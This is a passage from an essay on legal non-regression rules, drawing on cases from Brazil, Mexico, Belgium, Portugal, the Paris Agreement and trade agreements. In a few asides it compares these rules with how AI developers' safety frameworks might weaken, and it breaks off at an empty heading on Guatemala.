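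In September 2020 Brazil's National Environment Council, a rule-making body chaired by the environment minister, passed Resolution 500/2020, which repealed three older resolutions. One of them protected mangroves and a 300-metre strip of restinga, the scrub that grows on coastal sand. The government said that newer legislation had made the old rules redundant. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the repeal within weeks, and the full court later struck it down and restored the old resolutions. The council had removed the standards that made the protection work without replacing them. Hachez would drop the significance threshold for this kind of change.

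The other dispute concerned the Forest Code of 2012, which Congress passed to replace the 1965 code. It eased many of landowners' duties. Those who had cleared protected land before 22 July 2008 could avoid fines by joining a restoration programme, and often had to replant less than the old law required. The code also created a national register of rural properties, which made illegal clearing easier to detect. The federal prosecutor and a political party challenged dozens of provisions, many of them as regressions.

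In February 2018 the court upheld most of the code, including its main rules on past clearing. It struck down a few provisions, such as one that allowed sports venues on protected land. Justice Luiz Fux, who wrote the leading opinion, held that the ban on regression does not override democratic choice, and that judges should not condemn a rule as a regression while ignoring the compromises behind it.

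To decide whether a whole code lowers protection, a judge has to weigh a better register against narrower strips of forest along rivers, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Judges who try usually end up trusting the legislature. Comparing provisions one at a time is easier, but it will reveal regressions in almost any large reform. The Brazilian court mostly assessed the code as a whole and stepped in where a single provision was hard to defend on its own.

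Still, the two disputes differ in who made the rules as well as in how many there were. The judges may have deferred to Congress because it is elected and had debated the code for years, whereas the resolution came from a council under a minister. Either way, a government that wants to loosen one rule has some reason to include the change in a large package. A developer that rewrites its whole safety framework at once creates the same difficulty for outside assessors, whether or not it intends to.

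### Mexico, Panama and the Escazú Agreement

In November 2018, in amparo 307/2016, Mexico's Supreme Court ruled for two residents of Tampico who had objected to a municipal theme park at a lagoon where builders had cleared mangroves. The court ordered the authorities to restore the wetland and held that people who benefit from an ecosystem may go to court to defend it. That holding matters for one-way rules, which protect little if nobody may enforce them. However, the dispute was about damage to a place, and the judges did not have to compare an old law with a weaker new one.

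Courts can also lower protection. Prieur notes that in April 2012 Panama's Supreme Court provisionally suspended the protected status of the mangroves in Panama Bay.

The regional treaty on these matters is the Escazú Agreement of 2018. Article 3(c) names non-regression and progressive realisation together among the principles that are to guide the parties in carrying out the agreement. It defines neither principle and gives no test for deciding when a country has gone backwards. The agreement covers access to environmental information, public participation in decisions and access to justice, so a government that shrank a nature reserve after a proper public consultation would not obviously breach it. But the agreement does address cuts to the public's procedural rights, which Prieur counts as one form of regression.

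### Binding later majorities

Thomas Paine objected in the 1790s to any generation "commanding forever how the world shall be governed". The objection has more force in Belgium than in France, because removing Article 23 of the Belgian constitution requires an election and then a two-thirds majority in both chambers of the federal parliament. The French Parliament can override the non-regression principle by passing another statute.

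The moving baseline makes the problem worse. Article 23 did not itself set the level of protection that now binds legislatures, because each later tightening raises it. The Brussels government set the timetable for the 2025 phase in an order issued in June 2022. An elected parliament then passed a law to delay that phase and lost in court. A few ministers had in effect set a constitutional minimum with an ordinary order, and the parliament could go below it only with reasons that satisfied a court.

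Defenders reply that the parliament lost only because its reasons were poor. Hachez sees standstill mainly as a way to make legislatures measure the effects of their policies and think before they reduce protection. On this view, a later majority is still free to choose, but it has to show its reasoning. Prieur's argument about lasting damage also applies. The Court used a version of it when it praised the timetable for spreading the effort over many years with future generations in mind.

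The reply works as long as judges accept good reasons for a cut, and the phone-mast rulings suggest that they do. But the easier it is for a later majority to justify a cut, the weaker the protection becomes, along with the democratic objection to it. Belgian judges allowed almost every cut for years but were applying strict scrutiny by 2025, though the relevant words of the Constitution had not changed.

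Some Flemish politicians and experts now want to change the wording of Article 23. In 2025 an expert commission on permits in Flanders recommended revising it, and environmental groups called the commission's report one-sided (Schoukens, 2026, *National Report on Recent Developments in Environmental Law – Belgium*). That November, Geert Bourgeois, a former head of the Flemish government, argued in the newspaper De Standaard that it was time to rewrite Article 23.

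## Social rights: when a step backward can be justified

Belgian judges ask whether a legislature had a good enough reason to lower protection, but their test doesn't list what makes a reason good enough. A United Nations committee has developed such a list over decades for social rights, including health care, housing and pensions. The committee has rarely applied it, so Portugal offers better evidence on whether a duty to justify cuts restrains governments. Portugal's Constitutional Court ruled on a series of austerity budgets between 2011 and 2014.

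### Progressive realisation and the minimum core

The United Nations' 1966 *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* requires each state, under Article 2(1), to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards achieving the rights in full. States may do so progressively, because few countries could provide decent housing and health care for everyone at once. Lawyers call this duty progressive realisation. The companion covenant on civil and political rights requires states to respect those rights immediately.

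The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of experts, monitors how states carry out the Covenant. Paragraph 9 of its *General comment No. 3* (1990) warns states not to treat "progressively" as permission to wait. They must move towards the goal as quickly and effectively as they can.

This duty makes a deliberate cut suspect, because a state that already devotes all it can to these rights will provide less only if its resources shrink or it moves money elsewhere. The Committee therefore requires "the most careful consideration" of any deliberately retrogressive measure. The state must also justify the measure by reference to all the Covenant rights together, and show that it is making full use of its resources. On this reading, a government might defend closing a hospital wing to pay for primary schools, because education is also a Covenant right. The closure would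 be much harder to defend if the money went to a new parliament building.

The Committee is stricter about the essentials of each right. It holds that every state has a minimum core obligation to provide them. If a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic schooling, the Committee presumes that the state is in breach. A state can blame a lack of resources only if it shows that it has made every effort to meet these needs first. In later comments, the Committee treated any deliberate cut incompatible with the core obligation as a violation, whatever the reason.

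### How the test changed between 1990 and 2012

The 1990 comment dealt with backward steps in a single sentence. Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, found that the Committee did not return to the subject until 1999. The fullest version of the test is in paragraph 42 of the Committee's *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on social security. The test begins with a strong presumption that backward steps are prohibited.

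In May 2012, when many governments were cutting their budgets after the financial crisis, the Committee's chairperson, Ariranga Pillay, wrote to all member states. Pillay accepted that some adjustments are "at times inevitable" and set four requirements for them. The table compares the three versions.

| Element | 1990 comment | 2008 comment | 2012 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the state | Not assigned |
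| Alternatives | Careful consideration | State must have considered them all | Any other policy, or inaction, would harm rights more |
| Participation of affected groups | Not mentioned | A factor | Not mentioned |
| Independent national review | Not mentioned | A factor | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Not mentioned | Lasting impact counts against the cut | Only for the period of crisis |
| Necessity and proportionality | Full justification in light of all Covenant rights | The same, plus reasonable justification | Required |
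| Discrimination | Separate duty | A factor | Forbidden, and the state must shield disadvantaged groups |
| Minimum core | Separate duty | A factor | State must protect it at all times |

Christian Courtis, an Argentine legal scholar, argues that backward steps should face heightened scrutiny. Warwick agrees that the state should bear the burden of proof, since governments hold most of the information and employ large teams of analysts.

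### Portugal: a cut that survived and a cut that fell

Portugal began cutting public pay shortly before it needed a bailout. From 2011, state employees earning more than €1,500 a month lost 3.5 to 10 percent of their pay, or 5 percent on average. Opposition members of parliament challenged the cuts, and the Constitutional Court upheld them in ruling 396/2011.

According to *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny* (2015), a case note on twelve such rulings, the judges reasoned that the constitution protects the right to be paid but not a fixed amount. They accepted the cuts as temporary, although the cuts would last several years, because the government had presented them as a response to an emergency. The harder issue was whether the state could cut only public workers' pay. The judges allowed it because the cuts reduced spending quickly, because public money pays these workers, and because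 the loss stayed within certain "limits of sacrifice".

In May 2011 Portugal agreed a €78 billion loan programme with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. The 2012 budget kept the earlier pay cuts and added a larger one. Public workers and pensioners normally receive fourteen monthly payments a year, including one for the summer holidays and one for Christmas. The government suspended both extra payments for those on more than €1,100 a month and reduced them for those on €600 to €1,100. Losing both payments cuts annual income by 14.3 percent.

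In July 2012, in ruling 353/2012, the judges declared the suspension unconstitutional. The European Court of Human Rights' *Da Conceição Mateus and Santos Januário v. Portugal* (2013) reproduces long extracts from the ruling. The Portuguese judges accepted that the deficit had to fall and that the measure would help. But they found the difference in treatment out of proportion to the reasons for it, because most people with other kinds of income did not have to make a comparable sacrifice, however much they earned, and the government could have looked for the money in other spending cuts or broader taxes. Under the loan agreement, Portugal was to reduce pensions above €1,500, while the budget affected pensions of little more than €600.

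The judges based this ruling on equality and said they did not need to consider the other constitutional objections. They examined several factors on the Committee's list, such as how long the cut would last, whether there were alternatives and who bore the burden. But in an equality test, a court compares public workers with everyone else in the same year, while in a retrogression test it compares what people have now with what they had before. A government can therefore pass an equality test by making everyone worse off. Portugal's government partly did this in its 2013 budget, which included one of the largest tax rises in the country's history. The Court upheld the tax rises but struck down another suspension of holiday pay in the same budget, and this time the government had to pay it.

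In 2012, by contrast, the judges had ruled against the cut but let it stand for that year. The budget year was half over by July, and they feared that Portugal would miss its deficit target and lose the loan if they restored the payments at once. Two pensioners, who had each lost just under 11 percent of their annual pension, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected their case in October 2013. It found the cut limited in size, temporary and proportionate to an exceptional crisis.

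The Portuguese court thus rejected a cut that the Strasbourg court accepted. The two courts applied different rights, equality in Portugal and property in Strasbourg, but they also deferred to the government to different degrees. The Strasbourg judges generally accept a legislature's economic choices unless these are "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and they declined to consider whether Portugal had better options. Whoever writes a justification test also has to decide how strictly judges should review the justification.

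The requirement that cuts be temporary decided a 2014 case, in which the government proposed to keep the 2011 pay cuts until 2018 while gradually reducing them. The Court allowed the cuts for the rest of 2014 and, reduced by a fifth, for 2015. It rejected them for 2016 to 2018 because cuts lasting that long were no longer an emergency measure. The judges answered the argument that Portugal's European obligations required the cuts by saying that European law set a deficit target but let Portugal choose how to reach it.

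### Did the test soften under austerity?

Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, argues that the Committee's letter turned a demanding everyday rule into an emergency exception. Two of the letter's four requirements, on discrimination and the minimum core, already bound states at all times. Only the other two are special conditions for a cut: it must be temporary, and it must be necessary and proportionate.

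Read literally, the condition of necessity requires a government to show that every alternative, including doing nothing, would be worse for social rights. Warwick doubts that the Committee meant anything so strict, and notes that it shortened the phrase to "necessary and proportionate" when it assessed Iceland later that year. On the looser reading, a cut has to be necessary in view of the crisis, with due regard for rights. Somebody must then weigh a family's lost housing support against the economic benefit of the cut. The loss and the benefit have no common unit, and the government supplies most of the forecasts. If the figures are missing or unreliable, the Committee has only rhetoric to go on, such as the claim that there is no alternative.

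The Committee also did not explain in its letter what counts as a crisis, who declares one or how to tell when it is over. An AI developer could exploit the same gap in an escape clause that applies when competition becomes "exceptional".

The criticism is fair about procedure. The letter omits participation and independent review, which were the easiest elements for an outsider to check. An outsider can look up whether a government consulted pensioners' groups, but has to use judgment to decide whether a cut was necessary. However, the letter is stricter about duration than the 2008 comment, which allowed a permanent cut if the government had good enough reasons.

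The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2016) also did not accept pressure from lenders as a sufficient excuse. It told borrowing states that a loan condition requiring unjustifiable backward steps would violate the Covenant.

### Does having to give reasons restrain anyone?

Defenders of the duty reply, as Hachez does for Belgium, that a government has to examine a cut before it can explain it. The explanation also gives the government's critics something specific to attack. Warwick thinks the doctrine could work this way, but found that the Committee had seldom used it to do so. In the five years after the financial crisis, the Committee's published conclusions on individual countries mentioned retrogression only nine times. The Committee sends each government a list of questions before examining the country, and only three of the 207 lists available asked about possible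 backward steps. Greece and Portugal, which received two of the three, did not address the point in their replies.

The Committee's reviews are also infrequent and short. Wealthy countries had gone 9.7 years on average between their last two examinations, and the Committee has six hours to question each government. Ireland began its austerity measures in 2008 and faced the Committee in 2015, so a "temporary" cut could end before the Committee reviewed it.

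Even the word "deliberately" is ambiguous. It could mean that a government intended to adopt the measure or that it intended to make people worse off. Most scholars prefer the second reading, but governments rarely admit to that aim. Warwick gives the example of the United Kingdom, which adopted its austerity policies openly but disputed that they did harm. The Committee has never settled who must prove intent, so the people complaining will probably have to.

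It is also hard to decide what to measure. *Two steps forward, no steps back* (Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis, 2014) separates normative retrogression, where the legal guarantee gets weaker, from empirical retrogression, where people in fact enjoy less of the right. Anyone can see that a parliament has repealed a social housing law by comparing texts, but it takes years of evidence to show that demand has outgrown the supply of homes under an unchanged law. The Committee did find a violation of this second kind in 2017, in a complaint against Spain by people who had applied for social housing without success for twelve years. Warwick calls its handling of that case more rigorous than anything it had done before. A safety framework can weaken in the same way if its text stays the same while the developer's models become more capable, because a safeguard that was adequate for an earlier model may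 not be adequate for a later one.

The Committee has not made the test simpler to use. In *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* (2025), Warwick counts ten versions of it. In *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression* (2025), Warwick calls the result "at best, intricate and, at worst, incoherent".

Portugal offers better support for the defenders. Its Constitutional Court ruled on the 2012 budget less than six months after the challenge, and it could annul what it found unjustified. In April 2013 it struck down four of nine contested measures, which cost the government about €1.5 billion in planned savings, as JURIST's *Portugal court finds provisions of 2013 budget unconstitutional* (2013) reported. The finance minister, Vítor Gaspar, resigned that July. In his resignation letter, he blamed the Court's rulings, among other things, for undermining his credibility, according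 to the European University Institute's *Constitutional Change Through Euro Crisis Law* (2019).

The reasons a government publishes for one cut can also restrain its later decisions, even if that cut goes ahead. The legislature had defended the pay cuts partly by arguing that public workers had safer jobs than other people. In 2013 it passed a bill allowing the state to dismiss them if it could not find them a suitable post within twelve months. *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny* reports that the judges rejected the bill partly because the earlier defence had strengthened the workers' expectation that their jobs were safe.

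However, Monteiro (2015) disputes the accusation that the Court obstructed the government, and argues that its rulings were in line with government policy. The judges allowed lower overtime pay, a special levy on pensions, and an increase in public employees' working week from 35 to 40 hours without extra pay. They never questioned the aim of reducing the deficit. Their rulings mainly limited how much of the cost the government could place on public workers and pensioners, and for how long.

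## The Paris Agreement: each climate pledge must go further than the last

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, a country's new climate pledge has to be more ambitious than its previous one. Repeating the old pledge is not enough, though it would be under French or Belgian law. Most countries have raised their pledges on paper over the past decade. But no international body can force them to, their pledges are still far too weak to meet the Agreement's goal, and the United States has left the Agreement twice.

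### Pledges, deadlines and the stocktake

The parties to the Agreement aim to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and no other country has to approve it. Parties also choose the form of their pledges: some promise a percentage cut from a past year's emissions, others promise a cut from the emissions they forecast for a future year, and China and India have long promised to lower emissions per unit of economic output. These differences make it hard to compare two pledges, even from the same country.

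New pledges are due every five years. In between, the parties hold a global stocktake, a joint review of whether their combined efforts are enough to meet the agreement's goals. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 and found that the pledges then in force were too weak to meet the temperature goal. It assessed the parties only as a group, so no government was told that its own pledge was inadequate. Governments were supposed to use the result in their next pledges, which ran to 2035 and were due in February 2025. The second stocktake will end in 2028, two years before the next set of pledges is due.

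Under the progression duty in Article 4(3), a country's next pledge "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current" pledge and reflect its "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. The baseline is the pledge in force, not the country's actual performance.

New Zealand's latest pledge goes only slightly further than its last. The country had promised to halve its emissions from 2005 levels by 2030, and its pledge for 2035 is a cut of 51 to 55 percent. The requirement of "highest possible ambition" ought to rule out such a small increase if New Zealand could do much more, but somebody would have to establish how much more it could do.

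Article 4(11) lets a country adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". It does not mention lowering a pledge, and lawyers disagree about whether it prohibits doing so.

### How far "will" binds

The negotiators chose the agreement's verbs carefully. Parties "shall" file a pledge every five years. Developed countries "should" set absolute limits on emissions across their whole economies. American negotiators insisted on "should" in the final hours because "shall" might have required the Senate's approval. Each new pledge "will" go further than the last, and many treaty lawyers took "will" to express a strong expectation rather than an obligation.

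A committee of experts oversees compliance. It can open a case when a country has no pledge, but its rules bar it from examining what a pledge contains, so it cannot find that a new pledge is weaker than the last. Countries themselves explain why their pledges are ambitious.

The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in July 2025, in an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The unanimous opinion's central finding was that states must "prepare, communicate and maintain successive and progressive" pledges which together can achieve the temperature goal, according to the American Society of International Law. The court also held that a country does not comply just by filing a pledge on time, because the pledge's content is key, as IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action* explains. It treated 1.5°C as the primary goal and progression as increasing effort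 towards it, according to the summary in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025).

After this opinion it is hard to argue that progression is optional. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the judges gave no formula for deciding whether one pledge goes further than another. They also held that what a country owes depends on its responsibilities and means, so every government can dispute what it owes. The opinion will probably matter most in national courts, where judges can order a government to act. People in Brazil and Mexico had already gone to court over pledges filed in December 2020.

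### Brazil keeps its percentage and changes its baseline

Brazil's first pledge included a 43 percent cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2030. The December 2020 version kept that percentage but used a new, higher estimate of Brazil's 2005 emissions. With the same percentage cut, raising the 2005 estimate by a third would raise permitted emissions by a third.

| Pledge filed | Emissions in 2005 (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2030 | Permitted in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
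|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| December 2020 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| April 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53% | 1.2 |

Brazil's 2020 pledge would have had to be a cut of about 57 percent to keep permitted emissions at 1.2 billion tonnes. Six young activists sued the government in São Paulo in 2021 over the difference. In 2022 Brazil raised the percentage to 50, which still allowed slightly more emissions than the original pledge, despite sounding like a large step forward. Brazil returned to the original emissions level in 2023, under a new government.

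Brazil could partly defend the change. Its first pledge set a firm target only for 2025 and gave the 43 percent cut as indicative, while the 2020 version made the 43 percent firm. The new estimate for 2005 also came from better data, largely on deforestation. If better data raise the figures for every year, keeping the old limit would require a deeper real cut than Brazil had promised. But to justify the whole increase, the new methods would also have had to raise estimates of Brazil's recent emissions by about a third.

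This would not have broken a rule that protects the wording of a pledge, because the percentage never fell. It would be safer to express the pledge in tonnes as well, and to recalculate the percentage openly whenever the inventory changes. An AI developer could loosen its safety framework in the same way if it measures a model's danger against a reference point, such as what people can already do with other tools. As those tools improve, the developer can release more dangerous models without editing its capability threshold.

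### The Mexican pledge in court

Mexico's 2020 pledge had a similar flaw on a smaller scale. Mexico had previously promised to keep its 2030 emissions 22 percent below a forecast of what they would be without new policies. The 2020 pledge kept the 22 percent target but raised the forecast from 973 million to 991 million tonnes. Permitted emissions therefore rose by just under 2 percent, from about 759 million to 773 million tonnes.

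A forecast baseline is even harder to verify than an estimate of past emissions. Better data can eventually settle what a country emitted in 2005, but nobody will ever observe what Mexico would have emitted in 2030 without its climate policies.

Greenpeace Mexico challenged the 2020 pledge in court in 2021, relying on the right to a healthy environment and on the Mexican constitution's requirement that the authorities protect human rights progressively. Later that year an appeals court suspended the pledge while the case continued, which put the earlier one back into force. The judges only had to see that the new pledge allowed more emissions than the old one, which is much easier than deciding how ambitious Mexico ought to be.

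In November 2022 Mexico raised its unconditional target to 35 percent, which allows emissions of about 644 million tonnes. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the American climate envoy, John Kerry, had also been pressing Mexico to do more. Under the Mexican constitution, Greenpeace could ask a judge to compare two pledges and set the weaker one aside, an option the Paris Agreement does not offer.

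### The record so far

Most countries file their pledges late. For the 2035 round, 95 percent missed the February 2025 deadline, according to *UNEP*, Carbon Brief's news report on the yearly review by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). By September, 64 parties had filed. The total reached 113 on 9 November, just before that year's climate summit (Mongabay-India, *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action*, 2025), and 167 by 18 November 2026. A late country keeps its old pledge until it files a new one, so it can delay progression for a year or two by missing the deadline.

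The previous round allows a direct comparison of old and new pledges, because most countries were revising a target for the same year, 2030. UNEP examined the new or updated pledges filed by the end of September 2021. About 49 percent would lead to lower emissions than the pledges they replaced. Another 18 percent would not, and so appear to fail the progression test. UNEP could not compare the remaining 33 percent, mostly for lack of detail.

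*The new NDCs for 2035* (Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, found that only around 15 parties strengthened their 2030 targets in the latest round, and that these parties produce about 1 percent of global emissions. The new 2035 pledges do go further than the 2030 ones, and together they would lower global emissions by about 2.5 billion tonnes.

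Yet the new pledges leave the world further from its goal, because the emissions consistent with 1.5°C fall faster than the emissions countries have pledged. The gap between the two grows by 6 billion tonnes between 2030 and 2035, to 28 or 29 billion, under the older scenarios that many analysts use. Those scenarios assume that deep cuts began in 2020, which did not happen. Under a newer scenario that starts in 2025 and allows a large temporary overshoot of 1.5°C, the gap is smaller but grows more, by about 8.5 billion tonnes to 16 billion. A progression duty compares each country's pledge only with its previous one, so every party can comply while the collective gap grows.

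The UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, also adds up the pledges. Its 2026 synthesis report covers 127 new pledges from 154 parties, because the European Union and its members share one (Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient', says UNFCCC* (2026)). Together, the pledges would cut emissions by 6 percent between 2019 and 2035, or by 9 percent if poorer countries also meet targets that depend on outside help. A path to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 percent. The secretariat had estimated a 10 percent cut a year earlier, but it still counted the United States then and had to model many missing pledges (Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*).

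UNEP converts pledges and policies into projected warming by the end of the century.

| UNEP report | If countries meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The improvement in 2025 was smaller than it appears, and the latest round of pledges seems to have changed projected warming very little. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C, which leaves about 0.1°C from the new pledges. The higher figure in 2026 does not mean that countries weakened their pledges. Climate Action Tracker, which had already removed the American pledge in 2025, kept its estimate for the 2030 and 2035 targets at 2.6°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

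### Have the pledges changed what countries do?

Supporters of the Agreement judge it over a longer period. The draft decision for the November 2026 summit in Antalya, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), credited the Agreement with significant progress in lowering expected warming from more than 4°C "according to some projections" to around 2.6°C. The summit did not adopt the draft because the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text without clear references to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)).

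The size of that progress depends heavily on its starting point. The Source's *The climate action emissions evidence* puts expected warming at the time of the Agreement at 3 to 3.5°C, which would reduce the improvement from at least 1.4°C to between 0.4 and 0.9°C. Part of the progress is also due to cheap technology. UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. It also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but a government may adopt such policies for cleaner air or cheaper power, even without a duty to raise its pledge.

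Critics object that countries strengthen their pledges but fall behind in delivering them, and there is good evidence of this in individual countries. *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (NewClimate Institute, PBL and IIASA, 2025) projected emissions in 25 large economies under policies already in force. Fifteen were likely to meet their 2030 targets, which left ten not clearly on course for a deadline five years away. Only six were likely to meet their 2035 targets, but this is weaker evidence because governments still have years to add policies.

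A country can strengthen its pledge while weakening its climate policies, as Canada has done. Canada raised its pledge from a cut of 40 to 45 percent by 2030 to one of 45 to 50 percent by 2035, which satisfied the progression duty. But Climate Action Tracker lists Canada, along with New Zealand and the United States, among the countries rolling back climate action "at a staggering level". The Agreement's ratchet applies only to pledges. Parties must pursue measures aimed at meeting their pledges, but the Agreement does not forbid them to repeal a particular measure.

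Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C of global warming under current policies and 2.6°C if every government meets its 2030 and 2035 targets. Both are far above the goal, so the weakness of the pledges is a bigger problem than the failure to deliver them. The gap between the two projections is small partly because, where a country is expected to emit less than its target allows, Climate Action Tracker uses the expected emissions instead. The 2.6°C projection therefore already includes emissions cuts that governments haven't pledged.

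### Leaving the Agreement

A country that finds its pledge too demanding can leave the agreement, since any party may withdraw a year after giving notice. The United States first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, and its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 (Climate Resource's *One year on* (2026)). Its last pledge, which the Biden administration filed in December 2024, was to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent from 2005 levels by 2035, but that pledge no longer counts.

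The one-way rule may have contributed to the first US withdrawal. In spring 2017, President Trump's advisers argued about whether Article 4(11) allowed the country to lower its pledge. White House lawyers feared that it did not, and that opponents could use it in court against the repeal of climate regulations. State Department lawyers, and some of the Americans who had negotiated the text, replied that a country could lower its pledge and stay in the agreement. Trump announced the withdrawal that June.

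If the White House lawyers' reading influenced the decision, a rule meant to stop the United States from weakening its pledge helped lead it to abandon the pledge altogether. But Trump had campaigned against the Agreement and might well have left anyway. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on the first day back in office, which suggests that no rewording of Article 4(11) would have kept the country in. An escape clause can keep a party in an agreement if it wants a weaker pledge, but probably not if it wants no pledge at all.

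So far the damage to the rest of the system looks limited. Most other parties have since filed new pledges, and Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. The estimate leaves out any effect on other governments, which may do less if the second-largest emitter does nothing.

A country that leaves the Paris Agreement still has some climate duties. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that customary law, which binds all states whether or not they join a treaty, requires them to take care to prevent serious harm to the climate. A country outside the climate treaties has to show that its policies meet this standard. But customary law sets no five-year deadlines and requires no pledges that could be compared with earlier ones.

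It is also unclear which earlier pledge, if any, a country must improve on when it rejoins. The issue did not arise when the United States rejoined in 2021, because its new pledge was much stronger than its old one. A future administration might rejoin with a weaker pledge than the Biden administration's and argue that it had no "then current" pledge to improve on. A one-way rule that allows exit should therefore specify that a returning party starts from its last commitment, though this might discourage some parties from returning.

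### Do countries start low?

A country that must raise its pledge every five years has a reason to start low so that it has room for later increases. Economists have modelled this motive for trade treaties. India's record fits this account. In 2015 it pledged that 40 percent of its power capacity would come from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, and it met that target in 2021. It then raised the target to 50 percent, which it reached in 2025. India complied with the progression duty while meeting both targets well ahead of schedule.

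This could be unintentional, because hardly anyone in 2015 foresaw how cheap solar panels would become. The 2035 pledges are better evidence, since governments wrote them after seeing prices fall. Hooijschuur and colleagues find that the new pledges of China, India and Russia are weaker than what current policies are likely to deliver. China, for example, promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035 without specifying the peak level. If every country that is likely to beat its pledge instead emitted as much as the pledge allows, global emissions in 2035 would be 6.0 to 6.8 billion tonnes higher. That is more than a tenth of what the world emitted in 2025. The projections are uncertain, especially for China and India, whose targets depend on future economic growth, but the gap is probably too large to be just a modelling error.

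Some countries promised more than they could easily deliver, which is evidence against the claim that the duty to go further each time pushes everyone to start low. If it did, nearly all of the 25 large economies should be on course for their 2030 targets, but ten are not. Brazil's 2035 pledge would also require much deeper cuts than its current policies will produce. The rule may affect governments differently. Those that expect to hold power for decades have more reason to save easy gains for later rounds, whereas an elected government can take credit for an ambitious pledge and leave its successors to deliver it.

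Governments also made low pledges before any treaty required each pledge to go further than the last. In 2009 China promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent from 2005 levels by 2020. Many analysts thought at the time that this was close to what would happen anyway, and China reached the target about three years early. A government may pledge cautiously under any rule because missing a target is embarrassing.

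The Agreement is also a weak test of whether a ratchet leads parties to promise less, because breaking a pledge has few consequences. A government that can miss its target without penalty, or leave on a year's notice, has less reason to promise little than one that faces a court or trade sanctions. All parties have been under the same duty since they joined, so there is no group of countries without it to compare them with. The Paris record shows that some large emitters promise less than they expect to do, but it cannot show how much the ratchet lowers their pledges.

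## Trade agreements that forbid cutting standards to win business

Many trade agreements forbid governments from lowering labour or environmental standards to win trade or investment. Unlike the French and Belgian rules, these clauses are promises to competing countries, which can respond to a breach with tariffs. For a long time the clauses had little visible effect. In 2017 the United States lost a labour case against Guatemala even though it had proved that Guatemala failed to enforce its own laws. The next North American agreement made such cases easier to win. It also added a procedure for disputes at individual factories, which has helped workers in dozens of cases in Mexico.

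### Why rivals promise each other not to cut

Governments fear a race to the bottom, in which one country cuts its standards to attract business and the others have to follow. Suppose two countries each score 3 if both keep their standards and 2 if both cut them. If only one cuts, it wins business and scores 4, while the other scores 1. Each country gains by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and score 2 instead of 3.

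A treaty can stop this if it imposes a penalty worth more than 1 on any country that cuts. Cutting alone then brings less than 3, and cutting alongside the other country brings less than 1, so each country does better by keeping its standards, whatever the other does. If a country makes the same promise on its own, its rival still gains by cutting, and the country that promised is left with 1. A government can therefore sensibly refuse to make alone a promise it would make jointly with its rivals. Some AI developers' frameworks contain clauses about competitors for the same reason.

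The example assumes that lower standards win a noticeable amount of business, which is hard to prove in a particular case.

### From "inappropriate" to "shall not"

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 used the mildest wording. Article 1114(2), in its *Chapter Eleven* on investment, called it "inappropriate" to encourage investment by relaxing health, safety or environmental measures. A government that suspected another of doing so could only ask for consultations.

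CAFTA-DR, an agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, let a panel rule on a labour complaint only if it concerned a government's failure to enforce its existing labour laws. A country that repealed a labour law was therefore safer from a panel ruling than one that kept the law and ignored it. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, covers both repeal and non-enforcement.

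| Clause | What it forbids | Link to trade | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA, Article 1114(2) | Nothing outright; relaxing measures to attract investment is "inappropriate" | Aim of attracting investment | Consultations |
| CAFTA-DR, Article 16.2.1(a) | Repeated or sustained failure to enforce labour law | Complainant must prove an effect on trade | Panel ruling, then a capped fine |
| USMCA, labour chapter | Waiving labour laws, or repeatedly failing to enforce them | Panel presumes an effect when a government fails to enforce | Panel ruling, then loss of trade benefits |
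| EU–UK agreement, Articles 387 and 391 | Lowering labour, environmental or climate protection below its level at the end of 2020 | Cut must affect trade or investment | Expert panel, then compensation or loss of trade benefits |

During the Brexit negotiations, the EU feared that Britain would deregulate and undercut European firms. In the resulting EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, each side promised that it "shall not weaken or reduce" its protection below the level in place when the post-Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, if doing so would affect trade or investment. Either side can raise its standards and later return to that level without breaching the clause, so unlike Belgium's moving baseline, this one doesn't discourage improvements. The clause applies to the level of protection "overall" in each of several areas, such as health and safety at work, so a government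 can replace one safety rule with another if workers remain as safe.

### The case against Guatemala

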